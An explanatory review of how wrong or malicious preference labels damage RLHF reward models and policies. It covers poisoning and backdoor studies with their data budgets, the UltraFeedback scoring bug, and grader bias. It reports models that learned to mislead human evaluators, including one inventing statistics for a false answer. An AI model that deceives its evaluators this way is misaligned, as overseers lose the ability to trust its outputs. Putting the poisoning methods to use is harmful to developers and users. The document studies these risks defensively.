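Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model compares two answers, which are often quite different. In use, the model has to find good answers among many from the same policy. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) therefore recommends a best-of-N test. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model selects the one it scores highest, and a more trusted "gold" model scores that answer.

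Wu ran this test on 200 prompts with up to 64 answers each, using the clean reward model as the gold scorer. When the clean model also picked the answers, their gold score was 0.335 higher than that of randomly chosen answers. This gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero with half the labels flipped. Every corrupted model, including the one that had learned nothing, still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew.

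The highest score tends to rise as more responses are scored, even if the scores have nothing to do with quality. If scores are random draws from a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 averages about 2.3. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will see what looks like steady progress whether or not the scores track quality.

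Whether a damaged scorer still picks well depends on how far the best answer stands out. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on regret, the true reward lost by following an estimated reward:

regret ≤ c · E^(1/(3 − 2α)).

Here E is the squared error of the estimated reward, c is a constant, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the best answer becomes more clearly preferable. If E is 0.001, the bound is 0.1c when α is 0 and approaches 0.001c as α nears 1. An error in the scores that is almost harmless when one answer is clearly best can therefore be harmful when several are close. Answers sampled from a single policy are often close, which may be why selection gets worse even when pairwise accuracy looks good.

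Wu's test is biased in favour of the clean model, which is both one of the models compared and the one used to judge the results. But the test may also understate the harm, because reinforcement learning can push a policy much further than best-of-N selection does toward whatever the reward model overrates. *When Distance Distracts* gives a formula for how far best-of-N selection moves a policy from its usual output, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64.

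### The detection gap

Statistical tests can detect this kind of corruption. Wu used McNemar's test, which counts the pairs that each model alone gets right and checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. At 10% corruption, only the clean model is right on about 520 of the 8,552 test pairs, and only the corrupted model is right on about 445. The test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and corruption of 20% or more in all of them. Another test, which compares several training runs from each condition, detected every level of corruption.

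But these tests require a model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had enough clean labels to train one would not need the other labels. Wu calls this a detection gap, because the damage shows up in the margins and in comparisons with a clean model but not in ordinary accuracy. A developer with a single model that scores 66% cannot know that it could have scored 67% with clean labels.

In practice the gap is probably wider, because Wu tested every model on unflipped labels, while developers usually test on pairs set aside from the same graders' work. If graders flip 10% of the test labels at random, a model that is right on 67% of pairs will appear to be right on about 64%, and the developer may blame the lower score on the difficulty of the task. Systematic errors are worse because a model that has learned the graders' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them on the test,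 so corruption can raise its measured accuracy.

### Effects on the trained policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how label noise affects the policy itself. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on summarization and on dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, which they then corrupted. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

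With up to 30% of labels wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting point more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong, but training on completely random labels made it worse. The steeper drop occurs roughly where the table above would lead us to expect it, since the number of labels needed for a close pair quadruples between 40% and 45%.

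Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with errors that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at the same overall error rate. This seems to conflict with Wu's result, probably because Wu reversed every label among the closest pairs, while Gao's simulated graders became less reliable as answers grew closer but never favoured the worse one on average. If so, graders who are consistently wrong about hard cases do much more harm than graders who are merely uncertain.

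*TPMM-DPO* (2026) also found that label noise generally does damage. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over several rounds of DPO, and noise lowered the model's win rate, noticeably so in later rounds, apparently because errors accumulate when each round builds on the last. At 30% noise, ordinary DPO reached a win rate of 53.2%, compared with 58.9% for a method that merges models from successive rounds.

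Wrong reference answers also cause harm in subjects such as mathematics, where an automatic check replaces the reward model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error. Performance fell measurably when 20–30% of the answers were wrong. When all were wrong, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 11.4% lower than after training on clean data. Even at 10%, the model wrote shorter solutions to AIME problems, which suggests that the errors discouraged the long reasoning such problems require.

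These results can differ from reward-model accuracy because policy training searches for answers that score highly, including those that do so by mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that this search amplifies a reward model's errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) offers a small example of the difference. Its graders also say which of two preferences is stronger. When the experimenters flipped half of those judgments at random, one version of the method had a lower win rate but slightly higher test accuracy. The paper attributes the accuracy gain to the noise, which seems to have reduced overfitting.

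Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a reward model even when nobody adds label noise. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much the policies trained on them improved. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with that improvement and was a much worse guide to it than accuracy on the policy's training prompts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies language models that act as judges, found that the most accurate judge did not necessarily train the strongest policy.

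The result also depends on how long the policy is trained. In that study, a policy trained against a judge that had received extra training rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. A policy trained against the original judge was rated 542 at that same step. Comparing the final ratings would suggest that the extra training made the judge worse, although comparing the peaks would suggest that it helped. Studies of label noise that report a single win rate have the same weakness.

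### How clean are the clean labels?

Wu's clean model learned from ordinary human labels, many of them wrong. Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's graders on only about 63% of pairs, and Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%. The two estimates differ so much partly because many pairs have no clear winner, which makes it hard to say what counts as an error.

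*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found further signs of existing errors in human data. It ranked pairs by preference strength, meaning how far reward models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. Reversing the labels of the weakest 20% produced a better reward model. Many of those labels were probably already wrong, because preference strength is negative when the reward models favour the rejected answer. The result therefore may not contradict Wu, who did great damage by flipping close pairs. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, likewise took the success of their noise-tolerant training as a sign that standard datasets contain some corrupted labels.

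Wu's figures change if some labels were already wrong. If 15% were wrong at the start and 16.3% of all labels then flip at random, the flip formula gives a total of about 26% wrong, because some flips correct old mistakes. The smaller network's margin would then halve at 26% wrong labels rather than 16%. If a random 39% were wrong at the start, the clean model itself would have learned from preferences that had lost 78% of their strength.

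A noisy gold scorer also limits what the best-of-N test can detect. If the original graders rewarded confident but false answers, the clean model will too, and a corrupted model that selects such answers will lose no points for it. Gao and colleagues treat their 11-billion-parameter model's scores as correct, so their gold scorer has no errors by definition. Their results show how well a policy recovers that model's scoring, including any mistakes it learned from human labels.

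It is also unclear how a reward model's size affects the damage. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more. The larger of Wu's two networks tolerated twice as much corruption, but the networks also differed in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. In Shen's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter base model lost the most on HH-RLHF. Larger models may also be better at learning a pattern in the graders' errors.

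Most of these experiments flip labels by a simple rule, but real graders' errors depend on the answers they are judging. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is more realistic because it lets the chance of a flip depend on the content of each pair. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment with labels from graders known to be fraudulent.

### A scoring error in UltraFeedback

In one well-known case, errors went unnoticed in a widely used dataset. *UltraFeedback* (2023) introduced a large open collection of answers scored by GPT-4 rather than by people. GPT-4 rated each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique with an overall score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, used the overall scores to train a chatbot called Zephyr.

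Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the chosen answers by score and read some of them. Some poor answers had the top score of 10 even though their critiques were highly negative. The staff soon found hundreds of such cases, later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, and reported it to the dataset's makers. Argilla published its account on 1 December 2023, about two months after the dataset appeared. By then Zephyr had been trained on the faulty scores.

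Wu overstates the effect of the bug by writing that the corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the company stopped using the overall scores and chose winners by the average of the four separate ratings. This switch changed the chosen answer in about half the cases, but the bug may not have affected most of them. The new labels are not necessarily correct, either. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to a single winner involves a choice between values when helpfulness and safety conflict.

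Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, which differed from Zephyr only in the preference data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, Notus won 91.42% of comparisons and Zephyr won 90.60%. Changing half the labels hardly moved either score, so the benchmarks alone would not have revealed the fault, which Argilla found because people read the answers.

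## What can graders who mislabel on purpose achieve?

Random errors partly cancel out, but deliberate ones can all favor the same behavior, so a malicious grader can do more damage per label than a careless one. In published experiments, attackers corrupted between 0.3% and 5% of a preference dataset and made models write longer answers, praise a chosen brand, or comply with harmful requests that contained a secret word. The models' scores on ordinary accuracy tests hardly changed. But most of these attackers knew or controlled far more than a contractor who judges the pairs they are assigned.

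### What an attacker controls and wants

An attacker with the narrowest access can change only the labels, which record which answer wins, because someone else has prepared the prompts and answers. Some graders also write the prompts. With the widest access, an attacker can write the answers too, or add new pairs to the dataset. Researchers usually express how much an attacker can corrupt as a share of the dataset.

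The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to promote something, such as a product or a writing style. They may also want to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour only when a prompt contains it.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to get false labels into a dataset. An attacker could create fake accounts, infect a real grader's computer, bribe graders, or get hired through an outsourcing company. All of these cost money, so the researchers assume the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels.

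### Attacks that change only the labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a chatbot long-winded, which would cost its users money because companies usually charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Their attack, RankPoison, flipped about 16,500 labels, or 5% of a dataset of 330,000 comparisons. After training on the altered dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers averaging 86 tokens, up from 63 without the attack, and 73% of its answers were longer than the clean model's. When they flipped the same number of labels but chose them less carefully, the answers averaged 74 tokens, and 57% were longer than the clean model's.

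The cruder version also did more damage to safety. A separate moderation model rated 13.7% of the resulting model's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison and 7.4% for the clean model.

RankPoison had a surprisingly small effect on the reward model. The clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. The attack therefore removed the model's preference for shorter answers without making it prefer longer ones, and this was enough to lengthen the policy's answers by more than a third.

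Wu and colleagues needed fewer flips because they aimed only to promote one particular answer. They flipped about 90 labels (0.3%) in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs. The poisoned reward model then always ranked that answer above the alternatives, although the clean model had given it the lowest score in the dataset. They also trained a policy, this time promoting an answer picked at random. Before the attack, the policy chose that answer less than 1% of the time. It chose it 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

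Other datasets may be harder to poison. This one draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, so near-copies of the same answer appear in many pairs. Wu and colleagues give this as a key reason the attack succeeded. They also ran the language-model experiment only once. In two of their three simulated robot-control tasks, the best attack succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% of labels flipped.

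Three defences made little difference on the language model, even at 0.3%. They were removing unusual pairs, removing pairs with a high loss, and using a training method that adds randomness to the labels.

An attacker must flip a much larger share of the labels to make a model harmful on every kind of prompt. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and trained models with DPO. Without a trigger, they had to flip 25% of the labels, carefully chosen, to do about as much harm as flipping half at random, which is equivalent to deciding every label by coin toss. They call an attack of this size impractical in the real world.

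### Backdoors

Planting a backdoor takes far fewer labels. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a grader who both writes the prompts and judges the answers, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did. The grader wants the finished model to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret word, but to behave safely for everyone else.

Rando and Tramèr used the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons that Pathmanathan's group later used. Their clean reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When the prompt contained the secret word, this fell to 42.5% after they corrupted 0.5% of the data (212 pairs), and to 28% after they corrupted 5%. On prompts without the word, it stayed at about 74%, so a developer who did not know the word would not have noticed the corruption.

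The backdoor carried over to the policy less easily, and only when Rando and Tramèr corrupted about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 pairs, although 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one topic, such as murder. One reason is that the attacker cannot label the answers the policy writes in the last step of training. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the attack might be impractical. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts when training the policy. As a defence, they suggest having one person write each prompt and another rank the answers.

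DPO has no separate reward model, which may make it easier to attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that they could plant a backdoor by corrupting only 0.5% of the data. They asked GPT-4 to rate how harmful the model's answers were, from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when the prompt contained the trigger.

| Share corrupted | Passes over the data | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked for effect |
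|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 2 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 4% | 5 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After five training passes, mislabeling 0.5% of the data, chosen for its effect, did as much harm as mislabeling 4% chosen at random, so the attacker needed only an eighth as many bad labels. This reduction depends on long training as well as careful selection, because the 0.5% attack had almost no effect after two passes.

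To make that selection, the attacker also needs a model trained on the clean data, preferably the same model the developer will use. The most effective pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma. Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried several filters, mostly from research on image classifiers, which missed most of the corrupted pairs. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of those chosen for their effect, but it did not work well against those chosen at random.

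### Attacks that also write the answers

An attacker who can write answers can introduce content that the model would rarely produce by itself. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, positively or negatively. A language model wrote the planted answers, which closely resembled the originals. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of Reddit answers (1% of its size) and 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (nearly 5%).

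The poisoned reward models were as accurate on ordinary pairs as the clean ones, at about 72%. Baumgärtner's team then trained a policy in three rounds, each time keeping the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 32. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, attitude and dataset, where success meant that the share of answers with the wanted mention kept rising and reached at least 10%. That share exceeded 95% in most cases where the wanted mention was positive, and the policy brought up the name even when it had nothing to do with the question. Anyone who read the answers would notice such an attack. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases their share stayed at or below about 3%.

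These planted answers also went into the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns by imitating good answers. When the researchers used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's answers, few of the chosen answers contained the mention the attackers wanted until most of the policy's answers did. They therefore recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

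In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar attack on 21 open models, using DPO and a trigger. They altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that the winning answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

The results varied widely between models. The average increase over the four targets was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The increase was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 12 points for the 13-billion-parameter version. The effect also varied by target within a single model. Llama 3 mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often. A budget that works on one model is therefore a poor guide to the budget needed for another.

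### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

Collecting more data gives a developer some protection if an attack requires a fixed share of the labels to be bad, but none if it requires a fixed number. Theoretical work partly supports the view that attacks require a fixed share.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new pairs to a clean dataset in order to move the policy close to one the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows everything about the training and can write any pair. For single-turn answers, one of their bounds on the number of poisoned pairs needed comes to

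n ≤ (λw² + 2wN) / 0.278,

where N is the number of clean pairs, w is the size of the weights in the reward model that the attacker wants, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If w is 1 and λ is small, the bound is about 7N, or seven poisoned pairs for every clean one.

This is an upper bound, so that many poisoned pairs are enough, but fewer might also work. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the number of clean pairs from a quantity that does not depend on the dataset's size. For a large dataset the result is negative, so the bound does not rule out even a small attack. Their work suggests that completely redirecting a model could take a very large poisoned set, but does not prove that it must.

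Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, come closer to such a proof for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the labels before training. They study a simplified form of DPO in which each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, however far the training has progressed. The gradient is the direction and strength of the push that the data gives the model. The number of flips must be at least

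G / (2β),

where G is the strength with which the clean data pushes the model away from the attacker's target, and β is a DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. One flip can offset at most 2β of that push. If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips.

Since G adds up the pushes from all the clean pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. So in this model the attacker needs a certain share of the labels, at least when clean data opposes the target. This may also explain why backdoors need few flips. If no clean prompt contains the secret word, little in the clean data opposes what the model learns to do when that word appears.

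Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models trained with a lower β were easier to poison. In the formula, a lower β reduces the effect of each flip, but it also reduces the effect of the clean data.

In small tests, Yang and colleagues planted a known pattern of flips in data from Reddit, 7 out of 50 labels in one test and 10 out of 401 in another, and checked whether their algorithms could find it. The algorithms often did, and flipping the labels they found produced nearly the same policy as the planted pattern. This shows that an attacker who has the whole dataset can work out efficient flips when a solution exists, but not that 10 flips in 401 would be enough to make a commercial chatbot do something harmful.

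### What could an ordinary contractor do?

An ordinary contractor judges assigned pairs of answers, cannot edit them and does not see anyone else's work. The table compares this access with what each attack assumes.

| Study | What the attacker changes | What else the attack relies on | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and a clean reward model | 5% |
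| Wu and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset | 0.3–5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | The developer reusing the prompts | 0.5–10% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | Prompts and labels | A model trained on the clean data | 0.5–5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole pairs, which the attacker adds | Planted answers in the imitation stage | 1–5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts and answers | A language model to rewrite answers | 3% |
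| Yang and colleagues | Labels | The whole dataset and details of the model | 2.5–14% |

Such a contractor couldn't fully carry out any of these attacks. Even those that change only labels depend on finding the most useful flips in the whole dataset. The cruder version of RankPoison is a better guide to what one grader could do, because a grader could favour longer answers without seeing anyone else's pairs, but it still flipped 5% of all the labels.

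A contractor who wants to promote a brand is also limited to choosing among answers that the model writes. If one answer in a thousand mentions the brand, a grader who judges 2,000 pairs would see about four such answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers.

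A contractor's share of the labels depends on the size of the project. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, so each supplied 2.5% of the labels on average, more than some of these attacks require. The projects in Cox's report can involve more than ten thousand people, where the average share is 0.01%. The next table shows how many average graders would have to work together if all their labels served the attack.

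| Share of labels needed | 40 graders | 1,000 graders | 10,000 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 2 | 50 | 500 |

The real numbers would be higher, since many of the pairs a grader receives are useless for a given attack. But some graders do far more work than others, and a large project may consist of many small ones. A specialist who supplies a tenth of the chemistry labels has more influence over chemistry answers than these averages imply.

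One person spending ten minutes on each pair could label the 212 pairs in the smallest backdoor experiments in about 35 hours. In a dataset of a million pairs, 0.5% is 5,000 pairs, which would take more than 800 hours, but it is unclear whether a backdoor needs the same share of a larger dataset. Rando and Tramèr found that corrupting 3% of the data and training the policy for two passes was less effective than corrupting 5% and training for one. They think this suggests that the share matters more than the number of times the model sees poisoned prompts, but it is only indirect evidence about larger datasets.

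Many contractors in 2026 also write reference answers and rubrics, which gives them more access than these experiments assumed. The experiments corrupted preference pairs, so the amounts of corrupted data they used do not apply to reference answers or rubrics. One false criterion in a rubric can do more damage than one flipped label, but an expert who writes rubrics may also face more review.

### Account rings and compromised suppliers

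One person with many accounts can get around the limit on an individual's share. The man who told AlgorithmWatch that he had lost 40 accounts would have controlled 4% of the labels in a project with 1,000 equally active graders, or 0.4% in one with 10,000. The 4% share is within the range of most of these attacks. His taskers worked for money, and nobody has suggested they mislabelled anything on purpose, but a saboteur could rent accounts in the same market.

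A ring of graders is still limited to the answer pairs and tools the platform provides. Its members can pool what they see to help choose which labels to flip, but they cannot rewrite the answers. A project that lets graders write prompts would give the ring most of what Rando and Tramèr's attack requires.

A compromised supplier has much wider access. An employee who can edit the data before delivery may see the whole dataset and be able to change prompts, answers and labels, which makes even the attacks at the bottom of the access table conceivable. The employee might not know which model the customer will train, which would weaken the DPO attack that needs the least poisoned data. A customer who uses several suppliers also limits the share of the data that any one of them controls. But an insider may also be able to give much of the work to a dishonest grader instead of editing the data.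 If the former employee's account of Mercor is right, a manager there had his father do most of one specialist project. An arrangement like that would give a dishonest expert far more than 5% of the project's labels.

In these experiments, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The press reports on bad graders, including Cox's interview with a self-described saboteur, do not trace any fault in a deployed model to deliberate mislabelling. None of this evidence confirms an attack on a deployed model, but that is only mildly reassuring. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, so a developer could unknowingly release a model that contains one.

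## Why do confidently wrong labels look like correct ones?

Most wrong labels are probably not sabotage. Unqualified graders who judge answers by length, polish or confident tone all notice the same features. Their labels are therefore quick to give, easy to justify and likely to match other people's, just like labels from someone who knows the subject.

### What graders notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how reliably paid graders spot errors. They recruited native English speakers with perfect approval ratings on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. One group looked for ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5.

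The overall ratings fell most when a model had refused a reasonable request. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered them much less. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers inserted an answer to a different prompt, graders rated it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer can be off topic and still be true. The researchers suspect that graders form a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judge each separate error.

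In a second experiment, Hosking and his co-authors used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. Compared with these estimates, the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

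Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises ratings.

Reward models show a similar preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to answers and found that every reward model it tested preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes reward models that gave negative scores to hedged statements but also scored plain statements above ones that stressed their certainty. These models seem to reward the absence of doubt more than displays of confidence. Their training labels are a likely source of the bias, though some of it may come from the underlying language models.

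Some evidence suggests that tone matters less. *But it sounded confident* studied how lay people judge medical advice from a chatbot and found that confident or tentative phrasing made little difference. However, participants rated the chatbot as confident in both versions, so the tentative one may not have come across as tentative. They often recognised inaccurate advice but missed some errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Tone may explain only part of the problem, since people can miss an error in any tone if they don't know enough to recognise it.

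### When more labels make things worse

Suppose that qualified graders choose the correct answer to a hard question 90% of the time. Unqualified graders are drawn to a fluent false answer and choose the correct one only 30% of the time. If a share q of the graders is qualified, the share of correct labels is

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

This is more than half only if q, the share of graders who are qualified, is more than one third. Below that, most of the labels will be wrong even though everyone is honestly trying their best. The next table shows how often a majority vote is right, assuming graders are picked at random and judge independently.

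| Qualified graders | Correct labels | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 30% | 17% | under 1% |
| 20% | 42% | 38% | 29% | 5% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |

When 20% of graders are qualified, a single grader is right more often than a panel's majority vote, and a large panel's majority vote is nearly always wrong. A developer who responds to disagreement by hiring more graders from the same pool will still get the wrong answer, but with more votes for it.

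With the same 20%, a reward model trained on the individual labels settles at a margin of about 0.32 in favour of the false answer, however many labels it gets. If the developer instead trains it on the majority vote of 101 graders for each pair, about 95% of the labels on such pairs will be wrong, and the margin will settle at about 2.9. Majority voting is a common way to clean up noisy labels, but here it strengthens the model's preference for the false answer.

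The threshold depends on how badly the unqualified graders are misled. If qualified graders are right with probability a and unqualified ones with probability b, the required share of qualified graders is

(½ − b) / (a − b).

If unqualified graders are right 40% of the time, one fifth of the graders must be qualified. If they are right only 10% of the time, half must be. If they guess at random, the required share falls to zero, because their votes cancel out and a few experts can decide the result. Graders who guess therefore do much less harm than graders who are misled. The required share applies to each kind of question separately.

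In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) offer the untested hypothesis that stressful work could also shift many graders' preferences in the same direction, which averaging would not correct.

### Are graders ever worse than chance?

The example assumes that unqualified graders do worse than a coin toss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The evaluators saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged programs. They had ten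 minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests.

The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. "Wrong answers accepted" is the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators judged correct.

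| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgments wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF thus raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming, while the models hardly became more accurate. When the first reading model's answer was false, evaluators were right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Using 35% instead of 30% in the threshold example would lower the required share of qualified graders from 33% to 27%.

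The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and the students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's. In one case, the trained model invented economic statistics to support a false answer, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

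*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) identified serious faults in how the models had been trained. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, this made about 86–88% of the questions unanswerable, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

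The critics repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to 50%. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the policy to reason before answering. When they kept these changes but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But accuracy no longer fell slightly during training, as it had in the original setup, which suggests that the decline depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted.

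The critics tested only this setup. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it also lacked the story. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the prompts, but they did not repeat that training. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often can't check a long text either, but the paper had not mentioned this.

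The critics also did not rerun the human study. The faults concern how the models were trained, and the evaluators did accept most of the false answers they saw. The study therefore still shows that people under time pressure can do worse than chance when they judge persuasive false answers, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. The critics still find the risk plausible but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

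The faulty setup may even approximate training on unqualified graders' labels. A reward model without access to the story, much like a grader who doesn't know the subject, must judge an argument it can't check. A policy trained on such graders' labels might well learn to persuade them, although nobody tested that here.

### Do experts judge better?

All of Wen's evaluators were broadly suited to their tasks, so the study can't show how much expertise helps. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers who assessed replies to people in distress. Of the replies that the typical expert found dismissive, 48% seemed validating or understanding to at least one crowdworker. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% includes replies that only one crowdworker misjudged, so it overstates how often individual crowdworkers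 were wrong. But crowdworkers were also more generous than experts in another dataset, where they saw strong signs of one form of empathy in 50% of conversations, compared with 20% for the experts.

A grader's claim to expertise may be very weak evidence of skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform had not made clear what it meant by expertise. If so, some crowdworkers may have claimed it in good faith, but a customer who paid extra for them would still not have got more accurate answers.

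Persuasive wrong answers can also mislead real experts. In *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with written advice, and their diagnoses were significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system. A preference pair has a similar effect because it shows graders an answer before they have worked out their own. If persuasive wording lowered the qualified graders' accuracy in the threshold example from 90% to 70%, half of the graders would have to be qualified instead of a third.

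### Confidence

A developer can ask graders how sure they are and discount the doubtful labels, but this relies on graders knowing when they are guessing. It works on questions that most people get right and does harm on questions that mislead most people.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had people answer two-option questions and state their confidence. He then paired them without having them confer, and took the answer of the more confident member. In a visual search task, these answers were correct 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate member of each pair.

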